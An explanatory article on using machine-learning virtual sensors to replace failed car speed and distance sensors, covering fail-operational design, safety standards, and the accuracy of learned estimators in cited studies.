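# Machine-learning virtual sensors as replacements for failed car sensors: safety and assurance

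## What is a virtual sensor, and what does "fail-operational" require of a car?

A virtual sensor is software that estimates a physical quantity from other measurements. An electric car's charge gauge relies on one because no instrument can measure the battery's charge directly, so software infers it from current, voltage and temperature. Engineers now want to use virtual sensors for the harder task of replacing a failed speed or distance sensor, so that the car can drive on safely for a while instead of switching its automation off. Many of the newer virtual sensors are built with machine learning, and it is unclear how far they can be relied on for this task.

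Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while its occupant reads. To follow the lorry ahead, it needs measurements of its own speed and the gap to the lorry, and one of these signals fails or freezes at its last value. The occupant may need several seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, and the car travels 33 metres every second. In a driverless taxi, there is nobody to take over. Nothing steers the car if the driving system switches itself off, but if the system carries on, it lacks a current measurement that it needs for braking.

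### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives widely used definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

Suppose water gets into the connector of a wheel-speed sensor and corrodes a contact. The corroded contact is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When the contact opens, a wrong value, say zero, enters the controller's memory. That value is an error. If the controller passes the zero on as the car's speed, the speed measurement has failed.

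What counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Part 10 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), treats a component's failure as a fault in the larger vehicle function that contains it. A dead speed sensor is thus a failure for the company that made it and a fault for the driving system. A backup estimate doesn't repair the sensor, but it may keep the sensor's failure from becoming a failure of the car. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault tolerance, which means avoiding service failures when faults are present.

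### Fail-safe and fail-operational

The older response to a fault is to fail safe, which means the system stops performing its function and moves to a defined safe state. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, typically does this. After a fault, it shuts down, a warning lamp comes on, and the driver continues without it. The system gives up some availability (readiness to deliver correct service) for safety, but the loss is small because a competent driver is still in charge.

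A car that drives itself on a motorway has no such driver, and shutting the system off at 120 km/h is not safe. Some functions must keep working, so availability becomes part of safety. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, states that after a single failure, certain systems must remain operational long enough either to hand control to a human driver or to manoeuvre the vehicle automatically into a safe state. This limited requirement is the core of fail-operational design. According to Schorn, automotive designs need to tolerate only single faults because a car can usually reach a safe state faster and more easily than an aircraft can.

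How much performance the word promises is a matter of dispute. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the automotive literature and found that some authors ask a fail-operational system only to keep a core function alive until it reaches a defined state, while others expect it to carry on in full as if nothing had happened. Their own scheme rests on two quantities. For a given combination of faults *f*, the operability *o(f)* is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing the function, and −1 otherwise. The available performance *p*ₐ*(f)* is what the system can still achieve, and *p*ₙₒₘ is the nominal performance that one expects of it without faults. The regimes are then:

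- fail-operational: *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ
- fail-degraded: *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ
- fail-safe: *o(f)* = 0
- fail-unsafe: *o(f)* = −1

By these definitions, a car that drives slowly to the next exit using an estimated speed is fail-degraded. In the wider usage it is fail-operational, meaning it can keep performing a safety-related function after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. The wider usage fits virtual sensors better, since an estimate will often be less accurate than the sensor it replaces, and what matters in practice is whether it is accurate enough for the short drive that remains.

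The scheme ties each regime to particular faults, so calling a car fail-operational is incomplete without specifying which faults it can survive. A design that copes with one lost wheel-speed sensor may not cope with two. A system can also belong to a different regime from its parts. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. If motor A develops a fault and stops producing torque, that motor is fail-safe, and the steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque required. Similarly, a speed sensor that detects its own defect and stops sending readings is fail-safe, but the car is fail-operational only if something else can supply the speed.

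### How long the backup must last, and how good it must be

Emergency operation is the limited period after a fault in which the car keeps working until it reaches a safe condition. If no human takes over, the period ends in a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. In one of its examples, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder, slows gently to a stop and switches on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser rangefinder) might instead stop immediately.

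*Development and Experimental Validation of High Performance Embedded Intelligence* (2021) reports that a computing platform built in the European research project PRYSTINE hands its work to a backup unit in about 80 milliseconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time. Braking gently to a stop from the same speed, at 2 m/s², takes about 17 seconds and 280 metres, and the car may first have to cross a lane or two. An estimate that replaces a lost signal would therefore have to stay accurate for tens of seconds in traffic.

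The stopping places differ considerably in risk. Draft United Nations guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, mentions stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) is a standard for the manoeuvre that leads to the stop. Its first part covers the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be higher than society accepts. A car stopped in the middle lane at night is a plausible example. To reach the shoulder, the car has to change lanes at speed, so it needs to know its own speed and its distance from other vehicles. The quality of the backup may therefore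 determine which stopping places the car can reach.

The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of such a backup determines which requirements and safety measures engineers must apply when developing it. ISO defines four levels, from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Engineers determine the level by rating a hazardous event for the severity of the harm, the probability that people are exposed to it, and its controllability, which is the chance that those involved can avert the harm. Controllability is low for a car on a motorway without an attentive driver, which raises the level. Engineers assign the level to a safety goal, and the hardware and software that serve the goal inherit it, including any virtual sensor the goal depends on.

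In ASIL decomposition, designers give redundant requirements to separate elements and can then develop each one to a lower level than the safety goal would otherwise require. ISO allows this only if the elements are sufficiently independent. That condition is hard to meet for an estimator that uses the same sensors, wiring or power supply as the device it is meant to replace.

### Why manufacturers want software backups

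The obvious protection against losing a sensor is to fit a second one. Aerospace designs go further and use triple modular redundancy, in which three units do the same work and a majority vote settles any disagreement. The PRYSTINE engineers argue that carmakers cannot simply copy this, because aircraft are built in small numbers and their builders can afford it, whereas carmakers must balance dependability against cost.

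Besides costing money, a duplicate sensor adds weight and needs its own wiring, brackets and space in the vehicle. *Virtual Redundancy*, a July 2026 white paper from the German car-parts supplier Bosch, lists these burdens and proposes replacing some duplicate hardware with AI estimates supervised by independent monitoring software. The paper says this could save up to 30% of the extra hardware that safety requires, but it gives no test data for the figure, and Bosch has a commercial interest in the idea.

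Analytical redundancy means calculating a backup value from other signals instead of installing a second physical sensor. This is possible because a car's signals carry overlapping information. For example, wheel rotation, acceleration and the movement of a camera image all carry some information about speed. The calculation is also useful while the sensor still works, because the difference between the measured and predicted values, called the residual, can reveal a fault.

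### How a model learns to act as a sensor

Some virtual sensors are equations that engineers derive from physics, some are learned entirely from recorded data, and others combine equations with learned parts. *A Machine-Learning Approach to Synthesize Virtual Sensors for Parameter-Varying Systems* (Masti, Bernardini and Bemporad, 2021) describes the learned kind for a quantity that engineers can measure on a test bench but not in the finished product. They record the quantity on the bench together with the signals that the product will have. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters *θ* of a function *f* to minimize the sum of the discrepancies between the measured values *y* and the estimates *f*_θ(*x*) computed from those signals. The trained function then estimates the quantity without the bench instrument.

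The input is usually a short window of recent readings. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *MuViS*, a benchmark for comparing virtual sensors across different fields, write the task as

*ŷ(t₀) = f(x[t₀ − s + 1], …, x[t₀])*

where *x[t]* holds the readings of all the input sensors at step *t*, *s* is the length of the window, and *ŷ(t₀)* is the estimate for the present moment. It is not a forecast. One of their tasks is to estimate the lateral velocity of vintage racing cars, which is the speed of the car's sideways motion. There the window contains 12 signals, sampled 20 times a second for one second, so *f* turns 240 numbers into one.

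Several kinds of model can serve as *f*. Gradient-boosted trees take the whole window as one long list and add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, processes the window step by step and keeps a running memory. A transformer processes all the steps together and calculates how much weight to give each one when interpreting the others. On one set of lateral-velocity recordings, the LSTM's RMSE, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, was about a third lower than the transformer's. On another, a boosted-tree model did slightly better than both. Across all nine datasets, Brandt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the six models they tried (p = 0.209).

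### Three uses, and why the third needs its own evidence

Virtual sensors are most often used to estimate something that no sensor in the product measures, as in the lateral-velocity task. Masti and colleagues have this use in mind because of the cost of components in series production. A second use is to improve the signal of a working sensor, for instance by using other signals to remove noise from a radar distance measurement. The German research institute behind IDE+A's *ShapeFuture EU Project* is developing virtual sensors for highly automated vehicles, with greater precision as one aim. The third use is to replace a sensor that has failed.

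Good results in the first two uses do not show that an estimator will work in the third, because the failed signal may be one of its inputs. Estimators for the second use take that signal as an input by design. For example, an estimator of forward speed might learn to add 90% of the wheel-based speed to 10% of a satellite-based speed. With both sources healthy at 120 km/h, the estimate is 120 km/h, and a test would show excellent accuracy. If the wheel-based signal then sticks at zero (a stuck-at fault, in which a sensor keeps reporting one constant value), the estimate falls to 12 km/h. Removing the bad input and relying on the satellite signal alone might well work, but the original test never measured how accurate that would be.

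The first use has the same weakness, though less visibly. An estimator of lateral velocity may take forward speed as an input. If it does, it cannot be assumed to keep working when the speed sensor fails, let alone to replace that sensor. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, a follow-up to their benchmark, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) observe that virtual sensors inherit the vulnerability of the physical sensors that feed them. In their opening example, from medicine, a constant offset on one of six wearable-sensor channels caused large errors in a heart-rate estimate.

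More basically, *MuViS* did not test whether a car's surviving sensors can replace a failed one, since its experiments kept every input present and it left malfunctions to future work. Its task definition assumes that no input stream can be reliably reconstructed from another, so each contributes something the others lack. This is reasonable when the aim is to combine sensors, but a stand-in works only if the surviving signals contain enough information to recover the missing one. That is possible even under the *MuViS* assumption, because several streams together may recover what no single one can. Engineers have to establish whether they do for each signal, such as the car's speed or its distance to the lorry ahead. A test of the third use has to make the sensor fail, withhold its reading from the estimator, and track the error from that moment until the car has stopped.

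## How can a car estimate its speed when a speed sensor fails?

Production cars work out their speed mainly from how fast the wheels turn. A toothed ring rotates with each wheel, and a magnetic sensor beside it detects the teeth as they pass. If the ring has *N* teeth and the sensor detects two neighbouring teeth at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the wheel's angular speed in radians per second is

*ω* = 2π / [*N*(*t*₂ − *t*₁)]

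A wheel that rolls without slipping moves forward at *v* = *ωr*, where *ω* is its angular speed and *r* is its rolling radius. For example, a wheel with a radius of 0.32 m that makes about ten turns a second (62.5 rad/s) moves at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h.

Tyre slip is the main source of error. The rolling radius also varies a little with load, tyre pressure, temperature and wear. In *Vehicle Longitudinal Velocity Estimation Using Model-Based and Data-Driven Techniques*, a master's thesis written with the sports-car maker Bugatti Rimac, Macak (2026) considers this variation a minor source of error.

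The seriousness of losing a wheel-speed sensor depends on how many others still work. If one of four fails, the software can estimate the car's speed from the other three, and only has to correct for the outer wheels travelling further in a bend. On the rear axle, each wheel's speed differs from the car's by *ψ̇w*/2, where *ψ̇* is the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis) and *w* is the distance between the wheels. With a yaw rate of 0.2 rad/s and wheels 1.6 m apart, the correction is 0.16 m/s. A gyroscope measures the yaw rate, so this case needs no machine learning. Estimating speed is much harder if all four signals disappear together, for instance because the control unit that reads them loses power.

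### How slip breaks the link

A tyre has to slip slightly to brake a car. During braking, engineers define slip as

*λ* = (*v* − *ωr*) / *v*

Slip is zero when the wheel rolls freely and 100% when it locks. If the car travels at *v* = 20 m/s while the wheel's rotation corresponds to *ωr* = 18 m/s, slip is 10%. Software that assumed the car's speed equaled *ωr* would underestimate it by 2 m/s.

Braking force grows with slip up to a peak, which lies near 20% on most surfaces, and then falls. Anti-lock braking is designed to hold each wheel near the peak, so it needs the car's speed as well as the wheel's. If its estimate of *v* in the example is 1 m/s too low, at 19 m/s, the calculated slip is (19 − 18)/19 = 5.3% instead of 10%. The controller may then brake too hard, because the wheel seems further from locking than it is. With a target of 20% slip, it would slow the wheel to 15.2 m/s, at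 which the true slip is 24%. The same error raises the true slip more at low speed. At a true speed of 5 m/s and an estimate of 4 m/s, the controller would slow the wheel to 3.2 m/s, and the true slip would be 36%.

Slip also depends on the road. Macak gives typical peak friction coefficients of about 1.0 on dry asphalt, 0.6 on wet asphalt and 0.1 to 0.2 on snow or ice. On ice, even gentle braking can therefore make all four wheels slip at once, so that no wheel's speed matches the car's, even though every sensor works.

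### Reconstructing one braking signal from the other

Anti-lock braking uses the speeds of the car and the wheel, so one way to handle the loss of either is to calculate it from the other. *Fault Detection and Fault Tolerant Control for Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Abdulkareem, Humod and Ahmed, 2023) tested this in simulation. The model was a single wheel carrying a quarter of a car, 375 kg, and braking on dry asphalt from various speeds up to 130 km/h. A simple on-off controller had a target slip of 20%.

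They trained two small neural networks on 17,436 simulated samples. One estimates vehicle speed from the wheel speed and its rate of change, and the other estimates wheel speed from the vehicle speed and its rate of change. This can work because, at exactly 20% slip, *v* = *ωr*/0.8, so a wheel moving at 16 m/s implies a car moving at 20 m/s. The rate of change helps when slip is off target, because a wheel that is slowing very sharply is probably about to lock.

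On the test samples, the mean squared error was 1.12 for vehicle speed and 0.20 for wheel speed. For vehicle speed, that is a root-mean-square error of about 1.06, but Abdulkareem and colleagues give no units. An error of 1.06 km/h would be small, while 1.06 m/s would be as large as the error in the slip example above.

They then injected a fault during braking from 70 km/h by adding an error to the vehicle-speed signal. The error grew steadily from zero at 4 seconds to 10 units at 5 seconds, then shrank back to zero at 6 seconds. It did not throw off the reconstructed vehicle speed, whose inputs came only from the wheel. The residual closely matched the injected error, so it showed both that a fault was present and how large it was.

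The developers acknowledged a weakness in this design. The network that reconstructs wheel speed uses vehicle speed as an input, so a faulty vehicle speed reading would make its output wrong, and the resulting residual would make the healthy wheel sensor look faulty too. A follow-up paper, *A Hybrid Fault Detection and Fault Tolerant Control* (Abdulkareem, Humod and Ahmed, 2023), added a classifier that compares the current readings with the four most similar training examples to identify which sensor, if either, is faulty. The software then switches off the network that depends on the faulty signal. The classifier was correct about 99.5% of the time in testing, but the scheme assumes that only one of the two sensors fails at a time.

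That assumption matters because, as Macak points out, production cars have no single on-board sensor that measures the car's speed accurately and reliably. They estimate it, largely from the wheel signals. A fault that removes all of those signals may therefore remove both inputs the 2023 networks relied on. The networks were also trained on only one road surface. On ice, the same change in wheel speed would correspond to a different vehicle speed, so the relation they learned would probably not hold.

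### Integrating acceleration, and why it drifts

An accelerometer doesn't depend on the wheels. Starting from the last speed *v*(*t*₀) known to be good, software can add up the measured acceleration *a*:

*v*(*t*) = *v*(*t*₀) + ∫ *a* d*t*

Integrating acceleration to estimate speed also adds up the accelerometer's errors. A cheap accelerometer has a bias, an offset that is present even when the car isn't accelerating. A constant bias of 0.05 m/s² gives a speed error of 0.5 m/s after 10 seconds and 3 m/s after a minute.

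Gravity causes a second error because an accelerometer cannot by itself tell the pull of gravity along a slope from a change of speed. On a 1% slope, the component of gravity along the road is about 0.01 × 9.81 = 0.098 m/s². Without correction, the speed estimate is off by about 1 m/s after 10 seconds, too high when the car is climbing and too low when it is descending.

The table shows how both errors grow and how far the car would be from its calculated position. The middle row is the 17-second gentle stop from 120 km/h described in the previous section.

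| Time since the fault | Speed error, 0.05 m/s² bias | Distance error, same bias | Speed error, uncorrected 1% slope | Distance error, same slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 4.9 m |
| 17 s | 0.85 m/s | 7.2 m | 1.7 m/s | 14 m |
| 60 s | 3.0 m/s | 90 m | 5.9 m/s | 177 m |

In a bend, ignoring the car's sideways motion also causes an error. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s while turning at 0.2 rad/s, the acceleration error is 0.1 m/s², as much as the 1% slope causes. Correcting it requires estimating sideslip, a separate problem that engineers have studied on a Lexus test car.

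Satellite navigation can stop the drift when available. *Longitudinal speed estimation and road condition identification using Artificial Neural Networks* (Allisiardi, 2018) gives the accuracy of satellite speed measurements as about 5 cm/s along each axis. But the signal disappears in tunnels, degrades among tall buildings, and can arrive late. Optical sensors aimed at the road surface are another option, but Macak notes that they are generally too expensive for production cars and that mud can obscure them.

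### Hearing the speed in the vibration

Learned estimators can limit drift because an accelerometer's signal contains more than acceleration. It also contains vibration, and the vibration changes with speed. Suppose a road has ripples a distance *L* apart. A car travelling at speed *v* meets them at a frequency of

*f* = *v* / *L*

A car's vibration changes with its speed. Ripples in the road 2.5 m apart, for example, shake the car 8 times a second at 20 m/s and 4 times a second at 10 m/s. A neural network that has learned this relationship can estimate speed without adding to an earlier estimate, so its errors need not accumulate. It can also use other patterns in the car's motion. Most of the vibration dies away when the car stops, and in a steady bend, speed is roughly the sideways acceleration divided by the yaw rate, so 3 m/s² and 0.15 rad/s imply 20 m/s.

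Freydin and Or (2022) made an early attempt to estimate a car's speed from inertial sensors in *Learning Car Speed Using Inertial Sensors for Dead Reckoning Navigation*. They recorded three hours of city driving in Ashdod, Israel, with a low-cost inertial sensor (three accelerometers and three gyroscopes) and a precise satellite receiver that supplied the true speed. Their LSTM had only 12,860 parameters and reached an RMSE of 1.21 m/s on drives not used in training.

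They then drove the same car for four minutes in another city, Haifa. The speed estimate from directly integrating acceleration diverged quickly, while the network's RMSE was 1.08 m/s over the first 110 seconds. The network's error rose to 3.30 m/s when the road surface got worse, then fell to 1.72 m/s back on good asphalt. This recovery is consistent with an estimator that doesn't accumulate its errors. The increase on the bad road shows a weakness of relying on vibration, which depends on the spacing and height of the bumps as well as on speed. The network has no direct way to tell a rougher road from a change in speed.

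Or (2024), in *Learning-Based Speed Estimation from Accelerometer-Only Inertial Sensing*, dropped the gyroscopes and used only the accelerometer of a Samsung phone. The study covered 13.2 hours of driving on Israeli highways and city roads, including half an hour for the final test. Or varied the length of the window of readings that the network receives:

| Window | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
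| 0.25 s | 4.9 m/s | 2.50 m/s |
| 1 s | 2.9 m/s | 1.30 m/s |
| 4 s | 1.8 m/s | 0.72 m/s |

A longer window helps because it contains more repetitions of the same vibration. With the 2.5 m ripples at 20 m/s, a quarter of a second contains two cycles and four seconds contain 32. But each estimate then depends on four seconds of history, during which a car in an emergency may have lost much of its speed. The RMSE is also more than twice the mean absolute error, which means fairly good estimates were mixed with some very bad ones.

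Or's tests did not include other phones or cars. A sensor bolted to the car would have a fixed position and orientation, so a carmaker might do better than these results. However, Or's study reduced the signal to 20 readings a second, which can represent only vibrations slower than 10 cycles a second. At 120 km/h, a wheel with a circumference of 2 m turns about 17 times a second, so the vibration from an unbalanced wheel would be lost. A system for motorways would probably need a faster signal.

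Such a network may not be more accurate than plain integration in the period that matters here. With a bias of 0.05 m/s², integration takes about 22 seconds to build up an error of 1.08 m/s, the network's RMSE on good roads in Haifa. If the car had an accurate speed just before the fault and could correct for the slope, integration might be the better choice throughout a 17-second stop. With an uncorrected 1% slope, its error would exceed the network's RMSE after about 11 seconds. The two methods have complementary weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them.

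Xiao, Ren and Li (2025), in *An Inertial Sequence Learning Framework for Vehicle Speed Estimation via Smartphone IMU*, do so for phones that lose their satellite signal. They keep the integral and ask a network to estimate only its error. In simplified form,

*v*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *v*(*t*) + ∫ *a* d*t* + *n*

where *a* is the forward acceleration after removing gravity and *n* is the learned correction for bias and noise. This gives the network an easier job, because it need not learn from data that speed is the sum of acceleration. But each step still starts from the previous estimate. During training, the network receives the satellite-measured speed at the start of each window, while in use it receives its own last estimate, so a poor correction can carry over into the next step.

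An error of 1 or 2 m/s is too large for anti-lock braking, as the slip example showed. It may be tolerable for slowing gently to a stop on the hard shoulder, since 1.8 m/s is about 6.5 km/h. Whether it is tolerable for following another car depends on how well the car can still measure the gap between them.

### Electric cars have a second speed signal

If its wheel-speed sensors fail, an electric car can estimate wheel speed more directly from its motor. A sensor called a resolver measures the motor's rotation precisely, and fixed gears connect the motor to the driven wheels. Dividing the motor's speed by the gear ratio gives the average speed of those wheels. The conversion is not exact because the shafts twist under load and the gears have some play, so the motor can start to turn slightly before the car moves.

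In *Neural Network-Based Virtual Wheel-Speed Sensor for Enhanced Low-Velocity State Estimation*, Schäfke, Weber and colleagues (2026) used this signal in a Volkswagen ID.7. They aimed to improve wheel-speed measurements at very low speeds, for functions such as automated parking. Some production sensors have only about 43 teeth, so the wheel moves 4 to 5 cm between pulses. At 1 km/h, the pulses are about 0.16 seconds apart. To measure the true speed, they mounted reference sensors with 4,096 steps per turn on the rear wheels.

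The data came from one hour of recorded driving on asphalt and gravel, including emergency braking and bumps against kerbs. Of this, 70% was used for training, 20% for choosing the network's settings and 10%, about six minutes, for the test. The network receives five signals: the speeds of the two rear wheels from the production sensors, the motor speed, the drive torque and the brake torque. It returns corrected speeds for the two rear wheels.

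The network's mean absolute error was about 0.006 m/s, compared with 0.041 m/s for the production sensors. The engineers estimate that the network would use less than 0.1% of the capacity of a typical automotive microcontroller.

This is a large improvement to an existing measurement, but it does not replace a missing one, because the network has the production wheel speeds among its inputs. Schäfke and colleagues do not report a version without those inputs, and they did not test the network with failed sensors, so it is unknown what would happen if a wheel signal stuck at zero.

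One of their comparison methods is closer to a replacement. It takes only the motor speed and smooths it with a conventional filter that could run in a car. Its mean absolute error was 0.032 m/s, slightly lower than that of the production sensors, though they scored it against the average of the two rear wheels instead of each one. On this car, the motor signal might therefore be able to replace the rear wheel-speed sensors without any machine learning. But it cannot distinguish the left wheel from the right, and it does not help with slip, because the motor follows the driven wheels when they lock or spin.

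In November 2026, the same group published a follow-up, *A Hybrid UKF with Explicit Drivetrain Modeling for Low-Velocity State Estimation* (Schäfke, Weber and colleagues, 2026), that estimates the car's forward speed instead of its wheel speeds. They feed the virtual sensor's output into a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's motion from a physical model and then corrects the prediction with measurements, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. They developed the system on one electric car and then moved it to another without retraining the network. They left out the torque inputs to make this easier, since the same torque accelerates a heavier car less.

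Below 1 km/h, the virtual sensor cut the RMSE from 0.098 to 0.052 m/s on the first car and from 0.066 to 0.032 m/s on the second. The network's transfer to a second car is encouraging, since most learned estimators in this field have been tested only on the car they were trained on. But a rival version that models the twisting of the shafts with equations did about as well, reaching 0.044 m/s on the first car and 0.038 m/s on the second. This virtual sensor, too, still needs the production wheel speeds, and the tests concentrated on manoeuvres at walking pace, so they provide little evidence about a car that loses its wheel signals at 120 km/h.

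### A network trained on failures

In *RobustStateNet*, Dahal, Mentasti and colleagues (2024) trained a network on drives with simulated sensor failures. They altered recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives. In some, they set the readings of the wheel, steering or inertial sensors to zero. In others, they added random noise or slowly rotated the axes of the inertial sensor, as if its mounting had come loose. They used 900 drives for training and the other 100 for validation and testing.

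The estimator has two stages. In the first, three separate recurrent networks (LSTMs) process the inertial, steering and wheel signals. Another layer then calculates a set of weights, called a mask, that can reduce or remove the contribution of a faulty source. The network then predicts how the car has moved. The second stage runs ten times a second and uses another recurrent network to correct the prediction with simulated satellite measurements of position and speed.

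When sensors failed, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for speed was 0.021 m/s, compared with 0.164 m/s for a conventional Kalman filter. Without failures, the errors were 0.0003 and 0.028 m/s, respectively.

The excellent figures probably depend heavily on the satellite data, which Dahal and colleagues generated from the true positions in nuScenes. They added noise to the positions, so that half of them fell within 2 m of the truth, but they give no noise level for the speed. An error of 0.0003 m/s is less than a hundredth of the 5 cm/s that Allisiardi gives for satellite navigation, which suggests that the satellite speed fed to the network was almost exactly the true speed. The Kalman filter was also a fairly weak baseline. Its description includes no way for it to discard a failed sensor altogether, as a carmaker's software might.

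The researchers also tested the first stage alone, which is more relevant to a car in a tunnel. They gave it the correct starting position and let it run for 18 seconds on one recording, with randomly chosen failures. With a hard mask, which switches each feature fully on or off, its mean squared error was roughly fifty times smaller than that of a conventional motion model. With a soft mask, which only turns features up or down, it did barely better than the conventional model. This suggests that cutting off a bad signal completely helps. But the error measure combines position, heading, speed and yaw rate, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the speed estimate alone.

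### Good averages and bad moments

In a safety function, a rare large error can matter more than a low average error. Macak compared several estimators on this point, using a simulator with a human driver and a detailed model of a high-performance car. He developed them on two simulated drives and tested them on a third, which lasted about five and a half minutes. All received wheel speeds and inertial measurements with added noise, and none used satellite navigation. In the table, "high slip" means roughly the tenth of the test in which the worst-slipping wheel slipped most.

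| Estimator of forward speed | RMSE, regular driving | RMSE, high slip | Largest error, as a share of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Kalman filter | 0.86 m/s | 1.09 m/s | 3.5% |
| Neural network without memory | 0.54 m/s | 2.32 m/s | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 0.33 m/s | 1.75 m/s | 9.0% |
| Kalman filter with LSTM correction | 0.38 m/s | 1.09 m/s | 3.4% |

In regular driving, the LSTM's error was less than half the Kalman filter's, but under high slip the Kalman filter had the smaller error. The top speed is confidential, but if it was 250 km/h, the LSTM's largest error was about 23 km/h.

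Both networks made their largest errors when one wheel was slipping badly and the other three were behaving normally. The simple Kalman filter's error in those seconds stayed below 2% of top speed, so the data still contained enough information for a good estimate, and the networks evidently gave the slipping wheel too much weight. A failed wheel-speed sensor would similarly produce one signal that disagrees with the other three. Macak did not simulate a dead sensor, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that a network trained on healthy sensors will ignore a broken one.

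Earlier designs tried to keep misleading wheel signals away from networks, or to prepare the networks for slippery roads. In 2018, Allisiardi trained separate networks for dry, wet and icy roads and used a classifier to choose between them. In *A Hybrid Approach Combining LSTM Networks and Kinematic Rules*, Chen, Huang and Lv (2022) worked on cars with a motor in each wheel, which have no free-rolling wheel to serve as a reference. Their software averaged the speeds of the wheels that gripped the road and used an LSTM only when all the driven wheels slipped.

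In Macak's combined estimator, shown in the last row of the table, the Kalman filter produces an estimate and the LSTM adds a correction. The combination kept most of the LSTM's accuracy in regular driving, and its largest error was about the same as the Kalman filter's. Under high slip, when the wheels were least reliable as a guide to speed, it was no better overall than the Kalman filter alone.

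## How can a car estimate the distance to an object when a ranging sensor is lost?

Radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to an object directly, whereas software has to infer it from a camera's picture. Cameras are the obvious substitute for a lost ranging sensor, but software can also extrapolate from the last good measurement or use radio messages from the vehicle ahead.

### What each sensor measures

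All three ranging sensors send out a signal and use the delay of its echo. If the echo returns after a time Δ*t* and the signal travels at speed *c*, the distance is

*Z* = *c*Δ*t* / 2

Radio waves and laser light take about a third of a microsecond to reach an object 50 m away and return. Sound is much slower and fades quickly in air, so ultrasonic sensors work only over a few metres and mainly help with parking.

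Radar also measures relative speed directly. When the gap is closing at speed *v*, the echo's frequency is higher than the transmitted frequency *f*₀ by about 2*vf*₀/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. For a typical car radar at 77 GHz, the difference is about 5,100 Hz at a closing speed of 10 m/s. Most car lidars instead calculate relative speed from successive distance measurements. They resolve finer detail than radar, but bad weather affects them more (Rill, 2019, *Speed estimation evaluation on the KITTI benchmark*).

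A camera records the direction and brightness of the light that reaches it. A toy car nearby and a real car far away can cover the same pixels, so the software needs more information to tell them apart.

### Distance from apparent size

If the software knows the real height *H* of an object, it can calculate the distance from the object's height *h* in the image:

*Z* = *fH* / *h*

Here *f* is the focal length of the camera, expressed in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and the car ahead is 1.5 m tall. At 50 m, its image is 30 pixels tall. If the software measures 29 pixels, it calculates 51.7 m. At 100 m, the image is only 15 pixels tall, and measuring 14 gives 107 m. The error grows with the square of the distance, approximately as

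Δ*Z* ≈ *Z*²Δ*h* / (*fH*)

The table shows the error for several distances, and how fast the image grows when the gap is closing at 10 m/s.

| True distance | Height in the image | Error if measured one pixel too small | Growth of the image at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 60 pixels | 0.4 m | 24 pixels per second |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 1.7 m | 6 pixels per second |
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 7.1 m | 1.5 pixels per second |
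| 150 m | 10 pixels | 17 m | 0.7 pixels per second |

Relative speed is even harder to estimate. If the software subtracts two distance estimates taken half a second apart at 50 m, and each has an independent error of 1.7 m, the error in the speed is about 4.8 m/s. Radar can measure relative speed from a single echo. Averaging over more images reduces the camera's error but delays the reaction to sudden braking. Tripling the focal length *f* cuts the distance error to a third but, with the same image chip, narrows the field of view.

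The formula also requires the object's height, *H*. A sports car 1.2 m tall at 50 m has an image 24 pixels tall, and software that assumes a height of 1.5 m would put it at 62.5 m, a dangerous overestimate of 12.5 m. The same assumption would make a lorry seem closer than it is, which could cause needless braking.

Dividing the image height by its rate of growth gives the time until contact at the current closing speed, without requiring *H*. In the 50 m case, 30 pixels divided by 6 pixels per second is 5 seconds, whether the object is a car or a lorry.

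Software can also estimate distance without assuming a vehicle's height, by using the point where its tyres touch the road. If the camera is a height *C* above a flat road and the contact point is *y* pixels below the horizon, the distance is *fC*/*y*. With the camera 1.5 m up, a car at 50 m touches the road 30 pixels below the horizon. If braking tips the nose of the following car down by half a degree, the contact point moves up by almost 9 pixels. Software that doesn't correct for the tilt then calculates a distance of about 70 m, so the car overestimates the gap just as it is braking. A gyroscope or the lane markings can reveal the tilt, and apparent size is much less sensitive to it, so it makes sense to use both methods.

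### What learned depth adds

A depth network takes an image and estimates the distance to whatever is visible at each pixel. It can combine many cues, such as the size of familiar objects, their position on the road, how lane markings converge and which objects hide others. Engineers don't have to specify the height of every kind of vehicle.

A network's training determines whether it can give distances in metres. Rill compared two older networks. One, MonoDepth, was trained on pairs of images from two cameras side by side. It learned to predict how far each point shifts sideways between the two views, using shifts that correctly reconstruct one image from the other. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart, their focal length is *f* pixels and a point shifts by *d* pixels, its distance is *fB*/*d*. After training, the network needs only one camera.

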